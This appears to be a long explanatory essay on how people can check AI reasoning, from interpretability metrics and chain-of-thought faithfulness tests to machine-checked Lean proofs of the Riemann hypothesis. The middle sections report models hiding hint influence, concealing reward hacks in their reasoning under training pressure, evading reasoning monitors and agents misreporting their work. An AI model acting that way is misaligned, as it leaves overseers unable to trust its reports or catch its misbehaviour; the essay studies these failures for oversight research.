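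Scoring an explanation only by its number of active parts could favor a useless one. Someone could invent a separate part for every training text that only reproduces the model's output on that text. Each text would need just one part, but the parts would reveal nothing about how the model works and would fail on new texts. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay the same when the unneeded parts are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. They can't try every combination, so they test random ones and also search for the most harmful.

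They applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights and found about 10,000 parts, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position in a text. Most parts responded to recognisable kinds of text. Editing a single part changed which emoticons the model predicted, and this is better evidence than a sensible-looking label.

The description is much less faithful when the unneeded parts are switched off. With all the parts on, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82 percent of its training. That figure fell to 27 percent with random combinations of unneeded parts off, and to 12 percent with all of them off. The search for harmful combinations did more damage, showing that some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts change the output completely. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the difference from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps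 of searching and 40 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a description should survive every such search, because a thorough enough search can combine many tiny accidental effects. The same difficulty made worst-case proofs so loose. They have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They also aren't sure they are minimising the right quantity. They want a short description of the model's computation, and the number of weights it uses is "merely a proxy measure", but they know of no general way to measure how simple a part's computation is.

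### Adding the cost of understanding

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that includes the reader. Their compositional description length has two terms:

- the bits needed to describe a network's parts and how they connect
- the bits needed to relate each part to ideas that people already have.

They limit how far the explanation of each part may deviate from what the part does, instead of adding a term for errors. They then look for the shortest explanation within that limit, much as in rate-distortion theory.

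Suppose an engineer rewrites a network so that its description shrinks from 10,000 bits to 6,000. If the new parts are so unfamiliar that relating them to human ideas takes 5,000 more bits, the explanation is 1,000 bits worse overall.

The paper gives no general way to measure the second term, which depends on who is reading. Gauderis and colleagues concentrate on reducing the first and hope the second will fall with it, because the regularities a successful model uses are often ones people use too. They prove that shortening the description always helps if the coding system gives shorter codes to whatever people find easier to interpret. But designing such a system requires already knowing what people find easier. The paper reports no experiments, so how often the two terms fall together is still unknown. Gauderis and colleagues also concede that the usual measures of complexity assume unlimited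 computing power and so describe human readers poorly. The perfect chess program, with its few lines of code and impossibly long search, is an extreme case.

### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile turned to a more easily tested goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). If heuristic explanations capture how a network works, they should predict its average behaviour at least as efficiently as running it on random inputs does.

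*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's overview from the Alignment Research Center, compares sampling with heuristic estimation by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone tests 100 of these numbers at random and finds that 45 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 45 percent. A heuristic estimate starts from the assumption that even and odd numbers of prime factors are equally common and uses the tests only to correct for the 100 numbers tested, so it stays almost exactly at 50 percent, which is much closer to the truth. But if an unnoticed pattern had made one kind more common, the heuristic estimate would have missed it, and a larger sample would have revealed it.

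The center calls its methods mechanistic, which roughly means that they never rely on unseen behaviour resembling the behaviour already seen. According to the overview, nobody at the center has a clear definition of the word.

The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper gives a method for estimating the average output, over random inputs, of a multilayer perceptron with random weights. The method computes the estimate from the particular network's weights, without running the network.

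A single neuron shows why this can work. Suppose its input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Someone who estimated that average from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

The neurons' values in a whole network are related, so besides averages, the method tracks how pairs of neurons vary together and, in versions that need more computation, how groups of three or four do. It calculates these figures for each layer from those for the layer before and ignores relationships among larger groups, which have little effect in wide random networks. If the method tracks groups of up to K neurons, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width of the network. At K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error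 to an eighth.

For networks with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n, if the user wants a fairly precise answer. The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial, but the experiments used standard neurons. With the same computation, the squared error in networks 256 neurons wide was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

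The advantage is greatest for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30 percent of the true probability. That many random runs would almost always include no such event, giving an estimate of zero. ARC wants such methods mainly because a dangerous action by an AI system might be too rare to turn up in any test.

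But these networks were untrained, and the method relies on their weights being random. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random as the network learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods, in a contest run with the platform AIcrowd that also used random networks. The contest announcement says that the May methods break down as networks get deeper, and it calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". *AlgZoo*, which ARC released in January 2026, provides trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as test cases. The largest that ARC believed it more or less understood had 32 weights.

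### Objections to the programme

Some networks may have structure that nobody can find by looking at the weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. If an algorithm were hidden in a network's weights this way, studying the finished network would not uncover it. ARC proposes to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This might work for a developer, but the bank's auditor would have no such record because they receive only the finished network.

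Language models raise another difficulty, because they learn facts that have no explanation inside the network. A model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because the training text did. An explanation has to assume some regularities of this kind. But if it also assumes that "the model behaves well whenever people test it", it is useless for finding out whether the model is safe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) overview argues that researchers can learn about the world by sampling, as long as they don't rely on sampling to learn about the model. Training may have shaped the model, unlike the world, to look good to people. The distinction is sensible, but ARC has spent little time turning it into a method.

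The strongest reason for doubt is that ARC has not yet shown the full approach working on an interesting trained network. The overview says that researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in Christiano (2026), *Returning to ARC*, that every regularity in a computation very likely has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. But he gives less than even odds that finding explanations for networks is about as easy as training them. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 percent. He argues that the work is still worth pursuing because success would greatly reduce the danger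 from AI and failure might become clear within 6 to 12 months.

### Explanations for people and for machines

A person can check the 23-bit explanation of the circuit by hand. Explanations of language models are far longer, even when they are short compared with the model. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, naming the 205 parts used at one position takes about 2,700 bits, which is less than a page of text. But each part contains at least 1,536 numbers, so together they contain more than 300,000 numbers for a single word. In practice, people read a label for each part, based on the texts that activate it. The bit count doesn't include these labels, and a low count is no evidence that they are right.

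ARC doesn't intend people to read its explanations. When a reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, Christiano replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. It would not teach a person the rules of chess. If the program deliberately played badly in some positions, this would appear only as a lower predicted chance of winning there. Similarly, a person could get a number for how likely it is that an investigation of some action would find something badly wrong.

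That would help to verify an analysis without following it, as long as the person could state her question exactly and had good reason to trust the number. But a heuristic estimator, unlike a proof checker, can be misled by a selection of true facts. In the sum of square-root digits, the digit for 101 is 5 and the digit for 104 is 9. Revealing only those two raises the estimate from 90 to 95, although the answer is 78. The person therefore also needs to know how thoroughly anyone has searched for structure that would move the estimate the other way.

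She could test the estimator by comparing its answers with what actually happens. Wu and colleagues did this by running each of their small networks about 17 billion times. For a large model, and for the rare events that ARC most wants to predict, that comparison would usually take too much computation.

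## Written reasoning and summaries of it

Most people who want to know how an AI system reached a conclusion read what the model wrote rather than use estimators or bit counts. Language models now usually write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. For a hard problem this text can run to tens of thousands of words, so people often read only a summary of it, written by the same model or another one.

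Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to lend to a bakery. In the model's internal computation, the owner's surname raises the estimate of the risk, but the model never mentions the surname in its written reasoning. It discusses cash flow and competitors there, and notes that last year's accounts are missing. The summary of this reasoning omits the missing accounts. The loan officer reads "healthy cash flow, moderate risk" and wrongly assumes that the model looked at last year's accounts.

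If she only wants to verify the recommendation, the missing surname may not matter, as long as the reasoning is a complete argument and she can check every step. Solutions to mathematical problems often meet these conditions, but lending recommendations rarely do, because they depend on judgements about which facts matter, and she can check only the judgements that the text discloses.

### Planting a hint

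Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting an influence in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models. Young asked each model multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. One kind of hint was a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, for example, C. If the model then switched its answer to C, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful account would mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs, and the models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of them.

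Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had used the same six kinds of hint in 2025. By Young's account, they found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) led a model to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

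Young's own rates were higher, at 69.7 percent overall. They ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones, but faithfulness varied greatly with the kind of hint.

| What the hint stated | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
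| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning was least likely to acknowledge social pressure. This is probably the most common of these influences in ordinary use, since people often tell a model what they think before asking a question. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

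These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 percent in Anthropic's test and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the newer criterion was looser. For the hint about an expert, a method that accepted any matching keyword counted 97.3 percent of the texts as faithful, while a language model used to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint counted 53.9 percent of the same texts. Reasoning that begins "the professor thinks C, but let me work it out" and then reaches C by unrelated arguments would pass the keyword test and could well fail the other.

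Chance can distort the results too. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it for reasons unrelated to the hint, and if it picks at random among the three other options, it will choose the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by planting a wrong answer in open-ended questions that the model gets right without a hint. If the model then gives exactly that wrong answer, it is unlikely to have done so by chance.

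*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might cause a model to reconsider option C and find an argument for it that then determines the answer. The text would leave out what started the search but still give the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers can test whether this happened by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, but not by checking whether the text mentions the hint.

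### Reasoning that the answer needs

A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, using everything it has written so far as input, so it can use its own text as scratch paper. Suppose a model writes "47 × 86 = 4042" and then subtracts 1500 to get 2542. An engineer changes 4042 to 4142 and lets the model continue from there. If it now gets 2642, the answer depended on the written product. If it still gets 2542, the model either already had the result or corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues ran experiments like this on Claude models, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. Young reports that they found the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

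At the other extreme, a model may already have its answer and write reasoning afterwards that only seems to lead there. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes how to produce samples of both genuine reasoning and reasoning written after the fact. For the genuine kind, the researchers told a model to solve a problem step by step and kept the texts that reached the right answer. For the other kind, they gave the model the right answer and asked for convincing steps that led to it. They also made less artificial samples by adding "I think the answer is X, but I'm not sure" to questions the model had got wrong, and keeping the cases where the answer became right and the reasoning never referred to the suggestion. All these texts end in a correct answer, so a reader who checks only the answer can't tell them apart. According to the paper's subtitle, detection by the usual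 metrics "Fails Where Models Are Wrong", which is where a reader would most want it to work.

If a model can solve a problem only by writing out its reasoning, that reasoning is harder to fake because some of the necessary steps must be in the text. Someone who can't multiply six-digit numbers in her head can't replace her written working with an invented story and still get the right product. A model's steps may still be disguised. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that human readers can't interpret. The text can also contain every necessary step of a calculation without explaining why the model chose that calculation.

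The protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without writing. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with competition mathematics. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large, and the model no longer needs written reasoning for problems within the new range.

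AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions. In its overview, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

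New designs may further weaken written reasoning and summaries of it as checks on a model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. A model with recurrent depth repeats part of its internal computation before it writes the next piece of text, so it can do more work that doesn't appear in the text. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* adds that this had not been a problem with Astra in practice when the technique became public in September 2026.

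A model's written reasoning can reveal misbehavior even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, to catch it cheating on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. A single sentence about faking a test result is enough for the monitor to flag a problem, so it doesn't need a full account of the computation. But the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, and warn that developers could lose the ability to monitor it because of how they build and train models.

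### Training on what the model writes

One such decision is to let the training score depend on the reasoning, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks good. In October 2026 Google reported how this kind of pressure affected a model's written reasoning in one training run, especially what the model wrote about taking shortcuts. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to raise the score without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that just prints the results its tests expect.

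The measurements come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
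| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggested that the model was taking more shortcuts, but anyone who had monitored the run by searching its reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have thought it was giving them up. If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the 61 percent drop came from the model writing less about each shortcut or describing it in more innocent terms.

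Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the text probably caused the decline. This is one small run, and the figures may not carry over to larger models. The direction of the result agrees with earlier work by Baker and colleagues. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises their finding that models under enough training pressure learned to hide their intent in the reasoning and kept cheating.

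If training penalises reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, which may lower its score on the task, or by no longer mentioning them, which leaves its score unchanged. Training that rewards explanations for looking good therefore makes them more plausible without necessarily making them more faithful, and it removes the evidence a reader would have used to notice an unfaithful one.

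Written reasoning can become unfaithful even when training doesn't score it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75 percent of which were correct, so the model could score about 75 percent just by copying them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly copied wrong hints, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. The reasoning was more faithful under modified training methods designed to make the answer depend on it.

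*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) explains the incentive behind such results. Suppose a model earns 10 points for completing a task and loses 10 if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If it follows the rule, it completes half its tasks and averages 5 points. If it breaks the rule, it completes 90 percent and the monitor catches it one time in five, so it averages 9 − 2 = 7 points. Training strengthens whatever the model wrote on the way to a high score. If the model reasoned before a successful violation that the rule didn't apply, it will produce more reasoning like that, even though nobody graded the reasoning itself. A reader would then see an accurate record of the steps that led to the action, but those steps would be rationalisations.

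### From the reasoning to a summary

Readers who see only a model's final answer miss much of the information disclosed in its reasoning. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords connected with the planted hints. On average, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in the reasoning for about 87.5 percent of the changed answers, but in the final answer for only about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the models may have left the hints out because final answers are short and nobody had asked what influenced them.

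The loss matters because readers take the absence of any mention of an improper hint as evidence that the model didn't use one. Suppose a model relies on such a hint in 100 of 1,000 analyses, and take Young's keyword rates as a rough guide. Someone who reads the reasoning will find about 87 of the 100, leaving about 13 among the roughly 913 analyses that mention no hint, or 1.4 percent. Someone who reads only the final answers will find about 29, leaving about 71 among the other 971, or 7 percent. An answer that mentions no hint therefore lowers the risk only slightly from the initial 10 percent, but readers tend to trust fluent explanations too much.

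Summaries can also contain false statements. *Why do models task game* examines AI agents, mainly ones running on the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, that misrepresent the work they have done. In many cases, the agent's reasoning contains no plan to deceive. The agent typically writes a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done" and then gives an inaccurate report. The researchers don't know how much of this is intentional deception and how much is a habit that happens to produce false reports. They found that models that cheat more often as agents also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. Both behaviors could have a common cause, such as the developer's priorities.

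To expose a false report of this kind, someone has to compare it with a record of what the agent did, for example by looking for the test run it describes. Reading the reasoning wouldn't expose it. The comparison is feasible for one report on a few pages of work, but when the record is as long as a book, the person needs a way to divide up the comparison.

### Summaries of summaries

Recursive summarising is one way to make a summary of a long text easier to check. A model divides the text into sections and summarises each one. It then joins several of these summaries, summarises the result, and repeats this until one short summary remains. A person can check any step on its own by comparing a summary with the few pages it came from.

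Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used this method to summarise entire novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 on summaries written by people and on people's judgements of which summaries were better. People could judge quickly without reading the whole book because they had the models' summaries of its smaller parts. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5 percent of books. They kept enough of the content for a question-answering program that saw only the summaries to get competitive results on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about books and film scripts.

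Today's models write far better summaries than GPT-3 did, but small errors still accumulate when one summary builds on another. To summarize 300,000 words of written reasoning, for example, a model can cut the text into 100 sections of 3,000 words and reduce each to 300 words. It then joins these summaries in groups of ten, reduces each 3,000-word group to 300 words, and summarizes the ten results in one final text. This takes 111 summaries in three layers, and every claim in the final text has been rewritten three times.

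Suppose each rewriting distorts 5 percent of the claims it keeps, and later rewritings never correct a distorted claim. A claim kept through all three rewritings then has a 0.95³, or about 86 percent, chance of remaining accurate. If the final summary makes 15 claims and errors in them are independent, the chance that all 15 are accurate is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 percent.

| Claims distorted in each rewriting | Claims wrong after three layers | Chance that all 15 claims are right |
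|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 96% |

An error rate of 1 percent would be good for a single summary, but this one would still have about a one-in-three chance of giving its reader at least one false claim.

Checking every step would reduce the errors, but it takes longer than reading the original. The checkers would have to read 300,000 words for the bottom layer, 30,000 for the middle one and 3,000 for the top, plus the summaries themselves. However, a hundred people can share the work, and none of them has to understand the whole. A single reader can instead trace one important claim down through the layers, reading 3,000 words at each. Those 9,000 words take about 38 minutes at 238 words a minute, compared with 21 hours for the whole original.

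Tracing a claim back to its source can show that a summary distorted it, but not what the summary left out. Suppose one section contains the sentence "the last test did not finish", and each of three layers of summary has an 80 percent chance of keeping it. The chance that it reaches the final summary is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. If it doesn't, readers who start from that summary have no reason to open that section in particular. Information can also be lost earlier, between the computation and the written reasoning. If the reasoning mentions a decisive influence only 70 percent of the time, about the average in Young's test, the final summary mentions it about 36 percent of the time.

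Summaries can omit important facts even when every step passes its check. Suppose section 12 of an economic forecast assumes that interest rates stay below 5 percent, and section 80 considers what happens to house prices when rates reach 7 percent. Each assumption seems minor within its own section, so a good summary of either section could leave it out. The contradiction may be the most important fact about the forecast, but a checker who compares one summary with one section won't see it. To find it, someone has to suspect it and search the full text for every statement about interest rates. A model can do that search quickly, and the person can then check the two sentences it returns.

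## Machine-checked proofs that no one has read

A person reading a long argument can miss a contradiction between two distant pages. In mathematics, a computer can check every step if someone writes the argument as a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory people could check such a proof by hand, but it has so many steps that they leave the checking to software.

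### What a proof checker does

Suppose someone wants to prove that adding two even numbers always gives an even number. A whole number is even if it is 2 times another whole number, so we can call the two numbers 2m and 2n. The proof has to supply a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. The checker tests k in the same way regardless of who chose it or why. If k = m + n, the checker applies the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), finds the same expression on both sides and accepts the step. It rejects the proof if k = m × n, because no rule turns 2m + 2n into 2mn.

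Most AI systems that write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean comes with a lot of software that helps people and AI systems find proofs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that mistakes in that software should do no harm, because every proof also has to pass a small program called the kernel. Anyone who believes a theorem because the kernel accepted its proof is relying on the kernel, the axioms the proof assumes, and the specification (here, the formal statement of the theorem), without having to rely on the argument or its author. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, the contents of the proof are in theory irrelevant and "only its existence matters".

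The axioms are worth checking, because one false axiom can be enough to prove anything. The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026). Its researchers had found a bug in the way Lean cuts pieces out of a text. When they asked for a piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Together, the two answers proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the researchers needed only a few lines to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years.

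The proof relied on the output of compiled code, which Lean's kernel doesn't check, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records that reliance as an extra axiom, and anyone who listed the theorem's axioms would have seen it next to the three standard ones. Lean's developers fixed the most serious part of the bug within about three hours.

### Four questions about 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the hypothesis, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000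 pages, according to Torres.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which lists four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions to organise their check.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means what people think it means. He gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so this version is false: 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Any claim about "every natural number below 0" is true, since there are none, and the kernel would accept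 a one-line proof of it even if the theorem's name suggested an important result.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines. For results like these, the statement and its definitions may go unread, just like the proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a hasty effort would probably do lasting damage.

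The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Its formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is one line long and translates almost word for word into the description above.

The code must also compile, which means Lean must process every file without an error. This can require an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people reported compiling the code within a day, and they all got the same exported proof.

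Code that compiles may still prove something other than the claimed theorem. A library could define its own zeta function, or attach a famous name to a minor result. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

This comparison is worth making even when nobody suspects a trick. Buzzard points out that of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that every Lean file proved its paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw the two side by side could easily have assumed so. *The Footprint Moved* (2026), from the website Artificial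 Wasteland, describes a similar audit of the site's own pages. Six checkers accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, yet thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof is valid or gets past the kernel by exploiting a bug. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several checkers on the day of the release and posted the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

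| Program | What it checked | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler | All 175,187 files | No errors; finished at 16:43 UTC |
| Lean's official kernel | Every file again, one by one | Accepted at about 18:17 |
| nanoda, an independent checker | The exported proof | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, a formally verified checker | The exported proof | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
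| lean4lean, another independent checker | Every file, one by one | Accepted at about 21:55 |

The log also records some hitches. lean4lean reached its default limit on computing steps in five files, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it couldn't handle one of the definitions. Two slower runs were still going when Sutherland updated the page at 22:05. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports a separate set of checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Those checks, finished the next day, also found no errors and no axioms beyond the standard three.

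Assuming ten words a line, a person reading 238 words a minute would need about 16 months without a break to read the code once, while the fastest checker needed less than four minutes.

### Bugs in the checker

For many years, Lean's developers found very few bugs that could make it accept a false theorem, but in 2026 AI systems became very good at finding them. Breitner describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, in other Lean checkers and in rival systems. Some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. This possibility matters more when nobody reads the proof, though Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being told to.

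One protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Another is to check an export of the proof, a plain data file that can't run hidden programs on the computer that reads it. For the Riemann hypothesis, this file was about 62 gigabytes.

Several checkers could still share a mistake, especially one in Lean's logic itself. Breitner therefore wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. In a first attempt, the program justified each step in a simpler system based on set theory every time it ran, which was too slow. The next version, con-leche, does not need to do this because Claude, under Breitner's supervision, wrote a general proof that whatever the program accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche checks all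 of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The proof covers con-leche's code, but not the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A compiler bug could still make either program give a wrong result, but the two compilers are very unlikely to share the same bug.

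This reasoning is circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If that kernel has a bug, the proof about con-leche could be wrong. But the bug would matter here only if it affected that proof, made con-leche accept a false step in the Riemann proof, and went unnoticed by all the other checkers. The guarantee also assumes that set theory is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, though Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that the present foundations have survived a century of strenuous testing.

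A less obvious weakness is that one AI, Claude, was involved at several stages. It helped find the Riemann proof and wrote it in Lean, wrote con-leche and the proof about it, and ran many of the checks for Sutherland and Rubinstein. If the checks had been written opinions on whether an argument was sound, their agreement would have meant little. But they are mechanical, anyone can repeat them from the published files, and they include Lean's official kernel and nanoda, which are older than con-leche. It would be very hard to explain the result by an error that Claude repeated across this work.

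Size may become the bigger difficulty. De Moura mentions another Lean proof of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines, and says the current way of running external checkers can't handle projects that large.

### Shorter versions of the same proof

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, rewritten with Claude. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000. The compact edition passed all the checks the next day, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it.

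The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same statements. The simplified models discussed earlier all got worse as they got smaller, because they had to imitate a network's decisions. A shorter proof only has to pass the kernel, not imitate the longer proof, so whoever shortens it can remove anything the conclusion doesn't need.

Readers may need parts of a proof that the conclusion doesn't depend on. Stating an intermediate result separately and giving it a sensible name takes extra lines, but lets people see where the argument is going. In the earlier example of 8051, "83 × 97" is shorter than "90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7)", but only the longer version shows how someone might have found the factors. Sernau and colleagues apparently thought the readable edition justified almost four times as many lines. The logical extreme of shortening a proof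 is an instruction to try all possible proofs in order of length until one works. Like the perfect chess program, this instruction is very short but impossible to run to the end.

Even 76,000 lines of code are far from an explanation, so Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, has started a guide in the language of classical number theory. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. The guide covers only the original hypothesis about the zeta function, which it derives from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems. The main inequality, an upper bound for a certain weighted sum over powers of primes, is the hard part, and the guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

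| Version | Length | What it establishes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code | 17 million lines | The Riemann hypothesis and its extension to a wider family of functions | Any chance that a person reads all of it |
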